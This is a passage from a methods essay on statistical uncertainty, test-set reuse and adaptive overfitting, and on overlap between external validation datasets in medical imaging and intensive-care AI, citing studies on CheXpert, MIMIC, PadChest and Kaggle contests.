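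For small tests, Hanley and McNeil recommend an exact interval based on the binomial distribution. Ten correct pairs out of 11 give an interval of 0.59 to 0.998. The interval can also be calculated on the log-odds scale and converted back, which keeps it below 1 and here gives 0.55 to 0.985. In the simulations in *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve (AUC)*, this method performed well when one group was much larger than the other. With either interval, the PadChest test could not distinguish an excellent model from a poor one.

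Even the standard error is doubtful with so few positive cases. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compared the Hanley-McNeil formula with a method that uses the full set of scores, on 40 tests of drug-screening software. The two methods agreed closely overall, but disagreed most in two tests with 8 and 16 positives.

Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They randomly draw cases from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size, then score the model on it. They repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the scores to compute the interval. This avoids assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but resampling can't add variety that the test set lacks. If a model ranks all five positive PadChest cases above every negative case, every resampled set containing a positive case gives an AUROC of 1, so the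 interval has zero width.

In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) warn that such intervals hide uncertainty. They fitted smooth distributions to real results from 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks, drew thousands of artificial test sets from these distributions, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true score. The standard percentile bootstrap was the most reliable across settings. Even with 1,000 cases, however, the typical interval for AUROC had a total width of more than 0.05.

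The intervals usually failed badly when the classes were unbalanced. With 50 test cases, 18 of the 23 failures for balanced accuracy (the average of recall across classes) were in unbalanced datasets. Intervals for F1 have a similar problem. In simulations at 10% prevalence, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that 95% bootstrap intervals rarely reached even 90% coverage with 30 to 100 cases, of which ten or fewer were positive.

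A noisy pneumothorax score does not explain the strangest results in Rafferty and Rajan's experiment. They averaged the scores for six labels, so even a change from 0.5 to 1 for pneumothorax would move the average by only 0.08, far less than the gap between their two ResNets on PadChest.

### Telling a real fall from a chance one

Researchers use an external test to see whether a model's score falls on new data, but the original and new scores both have sampling error. Two tests with 187 positive cases each, like the one in MIMIC-CXR, would measure the difference in AUROC to within about ±0.04. Rockenschaub and colleagues found an average fall of 0.037 in intensive care, so a single pair of tests this size could easily miss a fall that large, or show one that isn't there.

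Hanley and McNeil calculated that a study needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases in each test for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in AUC from 0.90 to 0.825. Their formula gives about 594 of each for a fall from 0.90 to 0.863. Deaths in intensive care are common enough to meet these requirements. The Stanford test by Röösli and colleagues included about 650 deaths, which gives an interval of about ±0.02. Rare findings on X-rays are much harder to study.

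Comparing two models on the same patients takes fewer cases than comparing scores from different patients, because an unusually hard set of patients lowers both models' scores. Internal and external tests use different patients, so chance differences in how hard those patients are can affect the gap between the scores.

### Prevalence changes the share of correct alarms

Rarity also has an effect that more data cannot remove. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence:

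precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a pneumothorax alarm has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90 in both filtered datasets. Among 10,000 images at MIMIC-CXR's prevalence of 5.2%, 520 show a pneumothorax. The alarm flags 416 of these and 948 of the others, so about 30% of its alarms are correct. At PadChest's prevalence of 0.23%, it flags 18 of 23 cases and 998 other images, so only about 2% of its alarms are correct. Both prevalences depend partly on the filtering, so they may differ from what doctors in Boston or Alicante would see.

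Other common measures also change with prevalence. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives the example of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the counts of true and false positives and negatives. At the same sensitivity and specificity, the coefficient falls from 0.70 in a balanced dataset to 0.56 when a tenth of cases are positive.

A change in prevalence can also hide a real loss of performance. *Mind your prevalence!* constructs an example in which a model's sensitivity and specificity are both lower in the external test. Accuracy and precision still rise, because 90% of the external cases are positive, compared with 60% of the internal ones.

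One remedy is to recalculate precision at a common prevalence before comparing studies, as *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* (2024) did for brain scans. At a prevalence of 10%, the pneumothorax alarm would have a precision of 47% in both datasets. This makes the models comparable, but a hospital still needs the precision at its own prevalence to know how many false alarms its staff will face.

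### Why AUPRC can fall while AUROC does not

As a condition becomes rarer, precision falls at every threshold and AUPRC falls with it, while AUROC stays the same.

This seems to have happened in *Delta MEWS combined with SpO2 for identifying MEWS-based high-alert status*, a study of patients moved unexpectedly to an emergency resuscitation room. In its internal validation on patients from a different period, 48 of 145 patients were positive, and the model had an AUROC of 0.957 and an AUPRC of 0.921. In the external test, 15 of 231 patients were positive, and the AUROC was 0.934 but the AUPRC was 0.618.

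The change in prevalence alone could account for a fall that large. If a threshold gives a precision of 0.921 at the first prevalence, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 0.62 at the second. This is only a rough check because AUPRC averages over many thresholds, and 15 positive cases are too few to rule out some real loss. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise for small samples with strong imbalance, even though researchers often recommend them for such samples.

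AUPRC's dependence on prevalence is useful to a hospital that wants to know how its alarms will perform, but *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence is generally undesirable for comparing models. When a study compares hospitals, a fall in AUPRC is hard to interpret unless the study also reports AUROC and prevalence.

### Repeated images and single hospitals

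The standard-error formula assumes that cases are independent, but patients often have several X-rays. The full datasets average about 5.8 images per patient in MIMIC-CXR, 3.6 in ChestX-ray14, 3.4 in CheXpert and 2.4 in PadChest. Positive cases may be especially clustered, because a patient with a collapsed lung usually has repeat X-rays until it re-expands. We learn less about a model from ten images of the same collapsed lung than from one image from each of ten patients.

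A standard approximation for the number of independent cases is

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

where *k* is the number of images per patient and *ρ* is how strongly results from the same patient correlate, from 0 to 1. If the 187 positive images in the MIMIC-CXR test came from patients with three each, and *ρ* were 0.5, they would be worth about 94 independent images. The interval would widen from ±0.03 to about ±0.04.

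*Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation* shows how misleading confidence intervals can be when they treat repeated measurements from the same individual as independent. In its simulations, based on repeated blood tests in pigs, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true AUROC only 63% to 82% of the time when individual animals differed strongly. Researchers can largely avoid the problem by resampling whole patients instead of images. Putting all of a patient's images in the same split prevents leakage from training to test data, but does not make the images within the test set independent.

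Patients at the same hospital also share scanners, staff and labelling rules. For a test at several hospitals of equal size, the uncertainty about the model's average performance across hospitals is

variance = *τ*²/*H* + *σ*²/(*Hn*)

*H* is the number of hospitals, *n* is the number of patients at each, *τ* is how much true performance varies between hospitals, and *σ*²/*n* is the sampling variance at one hospital. Adding patients at each hospital reduces *σ*²/*n* but not *τ*. If AUROC varied between hospitals with a standard deviation of 0.05, even a perfectly precise score from one hospital would leave an uncertainty of about ±0.10 in the average AUROC across hospitals.

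One external dataset is usually a single draw from the population of hospitals, so it cannot show how large *τ* is. Pooch and colleagues' model, trained on ChestX-ray14, scored 0.682 at Stanford and 0.741 in Boston. Both datasets are large, so sampling error probably explains little of the gap. A team with only the Boston data could not have predicted the Stanford result, however many X-rays it tested. In Rafferty and Rajan's experiment, ResNet101 trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.895 on PadChest but 0.510 on CheXpert and 0.506 on MIMIC-CXR. The two low scores may reflect a fault in the pipeline, but the model would have looked excellent or useless depending on which external dataset was used.

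eICU is an exception because it covers 208 hospitals. Researchers who score them separately can estimate how much performance varies, although with fewer than 1,000 stays per hospital on average, many of the individual scores will be imprecise. Pooling all the stays into one score gives a narrow interval but hides the variation.

### How often papers report uncertainty

Most papers in medical imaging do not report confidence intervals. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2024) read all 221 papers on segmentation (outlining an organ or tumour in an image) from the 2023 MICCAI conference. Only one paper gave confidence intervals, and 54.8% gave no measure of variability. Even so, 83.3% claimed to outperform earlier methods.

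The team then estimated the missing intervals. Segmentation papers usually report the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the model's outline overlaps an expert's, from 0 to 1. The team used results from an earlier competition to fit a curve that predicts how much the Dice coefficient varies between images, given its average. The curve worked well on 56 other competitions. In the 77 papers with enough information, the median interval was 0.03 wide, while the median gap between the best and second-best methods was 0.01. In 64.9% of the papers, the second-best method's score lay inside the best method's interval.

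The winner may still be better despite that overlap, because both methods were tested on the same images, and an unusually easy or hard sample would tend to shift both scores in the same direction. A follow-up, *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025), estimated the probability that the runner-up was actually at least as good as the winner. It also added 126 papers on classification, the task of most of the X-ray models discussed here.

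The estimated difference in accuracy between two classifiers depends on the cases that only one of them gets right. Suppose one model is right on 75% of 500 images, another is right on 74%, and both are right on the same 67%. The first alone is right on 40 images and the second alone on 35, a difference of five images. With no prior reason to favour either model, there is about a 28% chance that the second is at least as good as the first. With 4,000 images and the same percentages, the chance falls to about 5%.

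In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images and the median lead in accuracy was 0.01. The probability of a false claim exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and it exceeded 30% in 58% of the classification papers and 25% of the segmentation papers. Only 13% of the classification papers and 10% of the segmentation papers tested whether their lead was statistically significant.

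The 86% includes claims that are probably true, such as one with a 10% chance of being false, so it does not mean that 86% of the claims were false. Only 43 of the 126 classification papers gave enough information to analyse, and the team had to assume how often two models were right on the same images, based on other datasets. The conclusion held when they varied that assumption. The 58% is more worrying because those papers had a probability of a false claim above 30%, and the maximum is 50%, the value for a tie.

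Confirming a gain of 0.01 in accuracy requires 4,000 or more test images, which large open datasets can provide but many hospitals could not collect alone. Accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. In the filtered PadChest data, a model that never predicts pneumothorax is right 99.8% of the time. The calculation also assumes that each paper's scores were not picked from several attempts. If a team tried several versions on the test set and reported the best, the chance of a false claim is higher than the estimate.

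## How tuning to a reused test set raises scores

If a team reports the best of 20 test scores, the result will usually be too high, just like the best of several validation scores. The error can grow if the team uses each score to decide what to try next. It might keep larger images because they raised the score, then test a new learning rate and keep it for the same reason, and continue for weeks. Each decision can fit the model a little more closely to the test cases, even though it never trains on them, and the resulting inflation in the score is called adaptive overfitting.

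The same cycle of testing and adjusting happens between teams. One group publishes a design that scored well on a public test set, and the next group modifies that design and tests it on the same cases. Even a careful team that runs its final model on the test set only once may benefit from hundreds of uncounted earlier tests on those cases.

Researchers can tune to a test set without bad intentions. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, describe "overfitting by observer", in which a researcher keeps adjusting a method to improve its measured performance. They cite an experiment in which this gave better-than-chance results on random data, where there was nothing to learn. Common software makes the habit easy. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, give the example of PyTorch, a machine-learning library.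 Its official example code for training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, checks the model on the evaluation images after every pass through the training data and keeps the best version. Researchers then often report accuracy on those same images.

### Limits with and without feedback

In theory, the possible error depends heavily on whether earlier scores influenced the choice of later models. Take one model, fixed before testing, and *n* test cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its measured accuracy differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2*e*<sup>−2*n*ε²</sup>. For *k* fixed models, the chance that at least one of them is off by more than ε is at most *k* times as large. Setting that chance to δ and solving for ε gives

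ε = √[ln(2*k*/δ) / (2*n*)]

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* measured accuracies, including the highest, are within ε of the true ones. CheXpert's expert-labelled test set has 500 studies, so for 100 models and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln(4,000)/1,000), or about 0.09. For 10,000 models, ε rises only to about 0.11, because it depends on *k* through a logarithm.

This argument fails if the hundredth model depends on the first 99 scores. A test with 500 cases can return 501 different accuracies, so if a team reacts to every score, its hundredth model could be any of about 501<sup>99</sup> different models, and the guarantee has to cover them all. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses this count to explain why the guarantee is much weaker for adaptive choices. The logarithm of 501<sup>99</sup> is 99 × ln 501, so *k* is no longer inside a logarithm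 and the possible error grows roughly like √(*k*/*n*). For 100 models and 500 cases, √(*k*/*n*) is 0.45. This gives only the rough size of the worst case, because it omits a constant factor, and does not predict that scores will be inflated by 45 percentage points.

A deliberate attack shows how feedback from a test set can greatly inflate a score. A team submits 100 sets of random yes-or-no answers for the 500 patients. Each set is right for about half of them, give or take two percentage points. Whenever a set scores below 50%, the team reverses all its answers, which raises the average score of the sets to 51.8%. The team then takes a majority vote across the sets for each patient. The vote is right for about 64% of these patients, although it contains no medical knowledge and would be right for only 50% of new ones. This inflation of 0.14 exceeds the limit of 0.09 for models fixed in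 advance.

Mania and colleagues note that the worst-case strategy resembles the ordinary practice of testing many models and combining the ones that scored well. The worst-case strategy starts from random answers, though, and nobody would build a clinical model that way.

These formulas are for accuracy. Recall depends only on the positive cases, so if 50 of the 500 studies show a condition, the limit for 100 fixed models rises from 0.09 to 0.29.

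### Inflated scores, wrong rankings and failure elsewhere

Tuning to a test set can inflate scores without changing which model ranks first. Suppose model A is right for 80% of all patients like those in Boston, and model B for 78%. If both teams tune on the Boston test set and gain three points, the models score 83% and 81%. Both scores are too high, but A still ranks first. If only B's team tunes, B scores 81% and A scores 80%, so the ranking is wrong as well. Inflated scores and wrong rankings are both different problems from a model failing at a new hospital.

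Now suppose A is right for only 70% of patients in Alicante, because the X-rays there look different. This drop comes from distribution shift, and a fresh Boston test set would not have prevented or revealed it.

In practice, the effect of tuning can still be mistaken for distribution shift, because an inflated internal score makes the fall to the external score look larger. If tuning had raised the internal scores in the intensive-care review by Rockenschaub and colleagues by 0.01, it would account for more than a quarter of the average fall of 0.037 that might otherwise be attributed to the new hospital.

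### New test sets for old benchmarks

One way to measure adaptive overfitting is to collect new test cases in the same way as the old ones and rerun the published models on them. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade. The team collected 10,000 new images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the original sources and labelling instructions.

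Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split each fall into three parts:

fall in accuracy = inflation from tuning + difference between the old and new kinds of image + chance error in the new test

Chance error is about one point at these sizes, so it cannot explain much of the drop. The other two parts cannot be separated using a single model, so the team compared models from different years. If tuning were responsible, the newest models should have lost the most, since they built on the most earlier results, but they lost less. On CIFAR-10, an early method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each extra point on the old test set went with 1.7 extra points on the new one for CIFAR-10, and 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

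The team concluded that the new images were slightly harder. Later work supports this for ImageNet. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a statistical bias in the procedure for matching the difficulty of new and old images. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, so tuning could explain little of the drop. Comparing models cannot rule out that the scores of all models, old and new, were inflated equally, but this would not affect the ranking.

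### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Contests on the website Kaggle allow a cleaner comparison. Kaggle normally divides the test cases at random into a public and a private part. Contestants submit predictions for every case but see only their score on the public part until the contest ends. Because both parts come from the same data, public scores that are systematically better than private ones suggest adaptive overfitting.

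Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, examined 120 of these contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, public and private scores were mostly close, even in one with 35,000 submissions. The top tenth of submissions showed some signs of overfitting, typically less than one percentage point. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), a position paper, cites these results as surprising evidence that overfitting was not the main problem with shared benchmarks.

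The exceptions matter more for medicine than the average does. Five of the 34 contests had large gaps between public and private scores. In one, the split was not properly random. The other four had test sets that were small or effectively small. One had 90 public cases, another had 209 private cases, a third had 100 private cases, and the fourth had about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these five contests as outliers and not as examples of adaptive overfitting, partly because small test sets give noisy scores even without overfitting. That is reasonable for a study of typical Kaggle contests, but test sets with a few hundred cases, or many recordings from a few patients, are normal in clinical research. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test cases to protect against adaptive overfitting.

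Its evidence is also weaker for AUROC, the measure that medical studies use most. For the 40 contests scored by AUROC, Kaggle released total scores but no results for individual cases, so the team could not calculate how much of each gap was due to chance. Instead, the team inspected plots for those contests, which looked similar to the plots for accuracy.

### Why the worst case is rare

Mania and colleagues suggest that one explanation is the similarity between published models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and counted how often two models were both right or both wrong about an image. The models agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if models of these accuracies made independent mistakes.

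Luck raises the best score in a group of models less when the models are similar. Suppose 100 models each have a true accuracy of 80% and are tested on the same 500 cases. If their mistakes were independent, the best model would score about 84.5% on average. If any two models differed on only 5% of the cases, the best would score about 81.8%.

The leading CheXpert models probably resemble each other too. *CheXbreak* (2021) describes ten models from the top of the public leaderboard. All ten were ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks, and many included DenseNets, a family of network architectures. How often the models agreed on individual X-rays would be a better measure of their similarity than shared architecture.

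*The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) offers a different explanation. It proves that the number of tests needed to reach a given level of score inflation grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. With two classes, learning that an answer is wrong reveals the right one, but with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it leaves 999 possibilities. When the researchers deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet's 50,000 test images, their best attack gained only about three percentage points after 5,000 tests, and it relied on an existing model to narrow each image down to a few likely classes.

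Most clinical labels have two classes, so they lack the protection that comes from having many classes. CheXpert has 14 labels, but each is a separate yes-or-no question, not one of 14 possible answers to a single question. The size of the test set also matters. On ImageNet, 5,000 tests is one for every ten images. With a test set of 500 cases, a doctoral student could reach the same ratio in a week by running 50 tests.

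Model similarity should still help with clinical data, but it cannot make up for a small test set. On ImageNet, even the simple formula for fixed models, calculated more exactly, guarantees that about 257,000 models can be tested with every score within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. With a test set of 500 cases and a true accuracy of 80%, the 95% interval for even a single model is about ±3.5 points.

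### An experiment with deliberate test tuning

Fregonara and colleagues measured what happens when researchers openly break the rule. They used five tasks and eight types of model per task. In each run, they:

1. divided the data at random into training, validation and test sets;
2. drew 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the starting values of the network;
3. trained a model with each combination;
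4. picked the model with the best validation score and the model with the best test score;
5. compared the test scores of these two.

They repeated this 30 times for each type of model, training 36,000 models in all. The difference in step 5 is the gain from tuning on the test set. The table gives the range of average gains across the eight types of model. Fregonara and colleagues report three of the test-set sizes. The sizes for CIFAR-10 and MRPC assume that the same share of the data went into the test set.

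| Task | Classes | Test cases (about) | Gain in accuracy (points) | Changes in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: recognise a photograph | 10 | 11,000 | 0.08–0.18 | None |
| CoLA: is a sentence grammatical? | 2 | 1,760 | 0.20–0.85 | One neighbouring pair |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 2 | 750 | 0.99–1.58 | One neighbouring pair |
| MNIST-1D: recognise a simplified digit | 10 | 740 | 0.72–1.56 | None |
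| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2 | 510 | 1.26–2.81 | None |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are tiny. In almost half of the runs, selecting on the validation set or the test set gave the same model, so tuning on the test set did not raise the score. On the replacement images that Recht and colleagues had collected, any advantage of the test-tuned models was indistinguishable from noise.

Gains were larger on smaller test sets. The number of classes seems to matter less here, since MNIST-1D, with ten classes, and MRPC, with two, had similar gains on test sets of nearly the same size. The tasks also differ in difficulty, so five are too few to be sure.

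Rankings barely changed when every model was tuned on the test set. Only two pairs swapped places, and their scores were so close that their order was a matter of chance. Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can reasonably compare test-tuned models with each other, provided they disclose the tuning. The comparison became unfair when one model tuned on the test set was compared with others tuned on validation data. In that situation, 18 of the 40 models moved up in the ranking.

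The experiment covers a mild form of test set reuse. Random search draws all 30 combinations without using earlier scores, so the smaller limit for fixed models applies. For 30 models and 510 cases, that limit is about eight points, and the largest average gain was under three points. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that a person who studies each result before choosing the next setting could raise scores further. They also cite Koleiev and colleagues (2026), who tuned a single model to the test sets of public leaderboards for ADMET (the properties that determine how the body handles a drug) and reached the top ranks.

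### Small tests and small leads in medicine

RTE is the task most like a clinical benchmark, with two classes and about as many test cases as CheXpert. The gains on RTE were 1.3 to 2.8 points. The mildest test tuning could therefore produce the one-point lead typical of the classification papers Christodoulou and colleagues analysed, if researchers tuned only their own method on the test set. How often this happens is unknown, and the gain for X-rays could differ from the gain for pairs of sentences.

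A rough calculation with AUROC shows how large the effect could be for rare conditions. Suppose 20 models have a true AUROC of 0.90, and their scores on the same test set have a correlation of 0.8 because the models are similar and share the same patients. With 187 positive cases, as in the filtered MIMIC-CXR test for pneumothorax, the best of the 20 would score about 0.013 too high on average. With 50 positive cases, it would score about 0.024 too high, which is most of the average fall that Rockenschaub and colleagues found between hospitals. These figures include only the effect of choosing the best score, without any feedback.

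Tuning for longer on noisy scores can also produce a worse model than stopping early. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, studied the ordinary search for good settings on validation data. In about 10% of cases, the settings that looked best were worse on new data than the default settings or the first ones tried. They single out small datasets as a concern.

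### Public and private scores in medical contests

Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared public and private scores in eight medical imaging contests on Kaggle. For each contest, they compared the noise, measured as the spread of the differences between public and private scores, with the winner's lead over a model at the edge of the top 10%. By their count, the noise was larger than the lead in five contests, although they name only four: lung cancer, schizophrenia, prostate cancer and bleeding in the brain. In these contests, the order near the top is weak evidence of which model is best.

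Only one of the eight contests, which asked contestants to outline a pneumothorax on chest X-rays, seemed to show clear overfitting. Its private scores were systematically worse than its public ones, by more than the winner's lead. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that such a gap can also arise if the two sets of images differ, so tuning may not be the whole explanation. Noise was a more common problem than inflated scores in these contests.

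Smaller contests have had worse failures. *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology* describes a contest on HPV, a virus that causes some head and neck cancers. The team that ranked first on the public leaderboard, with an AUROC of 1.0, finished last on the private one, with 0.52.

Contestants in a lung cancer contest could get a perfect score on the 198 public test patients without a medical model. *Reproducible Machine Learning Methods for Lung Cancer Detection Using Computed Tomography Images* explains that the leaderboard showed each score to five digits. Each score was the average of one penalty per patient. If a contestant gives a few patients distinctive probabilities and everyone else 0.5, each combination of true labels for those few produces a different score. The contestant can work out every label by repeating this for other patients. One participant published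 such a method during the contest, and several others copied it successfully.

Large changes in rank are weaker evidence of overfitting than they look. In a contest on outlining blood vessels in kidney scans, the second-placed team rose 1,022 places between the public and private leaderboards, and the third-placed team rose 568. *Vasculature segmentation in 3D hierarchical phase-contrast tomography images of human kidneys* describes the second-placed solution as overfitted to the private test set. But if the private scores were hidden until the end, as is usual on Kaggle, the team could not have used them to tune its solution. The rise seems more likely to be due to a difference between the public and private scans, or to luck. Roelofs and colleagues also point out that when thousands of teams have nearly equal scores, a tiny change in score can move a team by hundreds of places.

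### One contestant's decisions

The most detailed medical evidence on feedback comes from a contestant's analysis of a single entry. In *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026), Kooklan describes a contest to measure the thickness of a muscle and the length and angle of its fibres, with 103 public and 206 private test images. Many of Kooklan's submissions differed from an earlier one in just one respect, so after the contest Kooklan could check 65 individual changes against the private score.

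Large shifts in the public score usually carried over to the private score. Of the 29 changes that moved the public score by at least 0.01, 23 moved the private score in the same direction. Of the 21 changes that moved the public score by less than 0.003, only 12 did, barely more than expected by chance.

The late stages of the contest were the least productive. Kooklan tried 20 small corrections to a model that already worked well, and only nine moved the public and private scores in the same direction. The corrections in the final entry improved the public score by nearly 4%, from 0.248 to 0.239 (lower is better), but the private score stayed at 0.276.

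Feedback from the public scores also led to at least one wrong choice of model. Kooklan kept an older network for detecting muscle fibres because newer ones did worse on the public images, but the newer ones measured angles more accurately on the private images. A simpler version of the entry, meant to guard against overfitting, did worse on the private images than the more heavily tuned one because its main correction was also based on the public scores.

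This is one person's entry in one contest, and it involved measurement rather than diagnosis, but it fits the pattern in the larger studies. Feedback from a small test set can identify large improvements but becomes unreliable when the remaining differences are about as small as the noise. Many papers on established benchmarks report differences of that size.

### CheXpert leaderboard models on other X-rays

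Teams submitted their CheXpert code to the organisers, who ran it on a hidden test set. This limited feedback but did not remove it, because teams still learned their scores. *CheXternal* (Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) tested eight models submitted by different groups on 420 X-rays from the NIH, without further training. It used the Matthews correlation coefficient, averaged over five findings, and compared the models with radiologists on both datasets.

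| Average Matthews correlation coefficient | CheXpert test set | NIH X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Eight leaderboard models | 0.570 | 0.578 |
| Radiologists | 0.568 | 0.537 |
| Difference | 0.002 | 0.041 |

On average, the models' performance relative to the radiologists improved on images that nobody had tuned to. It should have declined if tuning had accounted for much of their CheXpert score. *CheXpedition* (2020) also reports that CheXpert-trained models worked well at another institution without extra training. For most findings, they detected more cases than the radiologists did at the same specificity.

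The change varied by finding. For an enlarged heart, the models' lead over the radiologists shrank from 0.077 to 0.025. For consolidation, the models went from slightly behind to 0.096 ahead. Tuning to the CheXpert test set should hurt the models somewhat on every finding, so a difference between the hospitals or their labels more naturally explains this mixed result.

The comparison has a serious weakness as a test of adaptive overfitting, because the hospital changed along with the test cases. The NIH images could have been easier for software, which would hide a loss from tuning. A different group of radiologists set the reference standard for those images. The team also chose them so that each finding had at least 50 cases, which may have affected the Matthews coefficient because it depends on prevalence. The radiologists' scores correct for some of these differences but probably not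 all. Large inflation on the CheXpert leaderboard therefore seems unlikely, but this study could not detect an inflation of 0.01 or 0.02.

A cleaner test would use new patients from the same hospital and period, with labels made in the same way. The patients whom the MIMIC-IV team withdrew from the public files could form such a test set for models whose developers never used the earlier version.

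### When the external test set is reused

Kaggle and the CheXpert contest kept the labels of their final test cases secret. Researchers who work with MIMIC, eICU or PadChest usually have all the labels, so they can test a model as often as they like, and they need not report how often they did. The reassuring results from contests may therefore understate the problem for these datasets. The ImageNet replication is somewhat reassuring because researchers had the labels of those evaluation images too, but that evaluation set had 50,000 images and 1,000 classes.

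Researchers studying distribution shift can tune to the external dataset in the same way. Suppose a group wants a model that works at any hospital. It trains on CheXpert, tests on MIMIC-CXR, changes the training method, and keeps the versions that do best on MIMIC-CXR. The group is now using MIMIC-CXR as a validation set, although it may still report the result as an external test. Because the group chose versions partly by their MIMIC-CXR scores, the drop in performance between hospitals looks smaller than it would at a hospital the group had never tried. Picking one version may inflate the score by only 0.01 or 0.02, but the drops that these studies try to measure are often not much larger.

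## External test sets that are not independent

Repeated tuning can spoil an external test, but so can overlap with the training data, such as shared patients, a shared hospital or labels produced by the same software. A network may also have been pretrained on the test images before the study began. Any such overlap can raise a score or hide a weakness that a more independent test would have exposed.

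### The same patients in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012 and MIMIC-IV covers 2008 to 2022. They share their admissions from 2008 to 2012, so training on one and testing on the other is not a fully independent test across time. Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2022), in *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*, explain that the MIMIC team kept these years in MIMIC-IV to make it as large as possible.

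Researchers cannot easily remove the duplicates, because a patient who appears in both datasets has unrelated patient numbers and dates in each. The MIMIC team assigned new patient numbers in MIMIC-IV and changed how it disguised dates. MIMIC-III preserves the season and the day of the week, while MIMIC-IV preserves the approximate year instead, which the team had come to consider more useful. Grundmann and colleagues matched patients between the two datasets for their study of clinical notes, but ordinary users have no key for doing this.

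In 2022 Johnson and colleagues released a subset of MIMIC-III that shares no patients with MIMIC-IV. The hospital's intensive-care units used a record system called CareVue until 2008, and MIMIC-III records which system each stay came from. The team first kept only the CareVue stays, which limits the subset to 2001–2008. Someone treated in 2005 might have come back in 2010 and so also appear in MIMIC-IV, so the team then removed the 6,636 people who had a hospital stay in MIMIC-IV. According to *Correlation between blood urea nitrogen/albumin levels and 30-day all-cause mortality*, a study that used the subset, 23,692 patients remain, so the second step removed about 22% of the CareVue patients.

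Johnson and colleagues warn that this step biases the subset towards deaths. It removed only survivors, because a patient who died in 2005 could not return in 2010. If 10% of the CareVue patients had died in hospital, for example, the share in the subset would be 12.8%, and a model with accurate probabilities would seem to underestimate the risk.

A few patients may also still be in both the subset and MIMIC-IV, because the team compared the subset with version 2.0. Version 3.0 later added stays from 2020 to 2022, according to Johnson and colleagues, so someone treated in 2006 and not again until 2021 would now be in both.

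Even without shared patients, the subset comes from the same Boston hospital and region as the training data. The model is also trained on patients from 2008 onwards and tested on earlier ones, whereas a hospital needs to know how the model will do on later patients.

### How published studies handle the overlap

Several studies have used CareVue patients to avoid the problem. In *OmniTFT*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-IV to forecast vital signs and laboratory results, then tested it on 4,188 admissions from the CareVue subset and 23,238 from eICU. *Lactate as a predictive biomarker and therapeutic target*, a study of kidney injury after heart surgery, also excluded the overlapping patients. *Developing and validating a machine learning pharmaceutical therapy recommender system*, on drugs for schizophrenia, used CareVue patients and added a public dataset from a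 Chicago hospital group, which changes the hospital and region as well as the period.

Other studies treat the full MIMIC-III as a separate group of patients. *Machine learning for the prediction of 1-year mortality* describes it as coming from a different period than MIMIC-IV, which is true only of the years before 2008. In *Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis after surgery to remove a blood clot from inside the skull, then used MIMIC-III for "temporal external validation". Their description of how they selected patients does not mention removing those who appear in both datasets.

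The study applied the same entry criteria to both datasets, so a patient who qualified in 2010, a year both datasets cover, should appear in both. If a third of the 221 MIMIC-III patients came from the shared years, about 74 would also be in the MIMIC-IV group, and about 52 of those would be in the 70% of that group used to train the model.

The scores show no sign that shared patients greatly inflated the MIMIC-III result. AUROC was 0.794 in the internal test, 0.820 on MIMIC-III and 0.837 on eICU, which shares no patients with either. But only 65 of the MIMIC-III patients had sepsis, so the MIMIC-III AUROC has an interval of about ±0.07, which is too wide to detect an inflation of a few hundredths.

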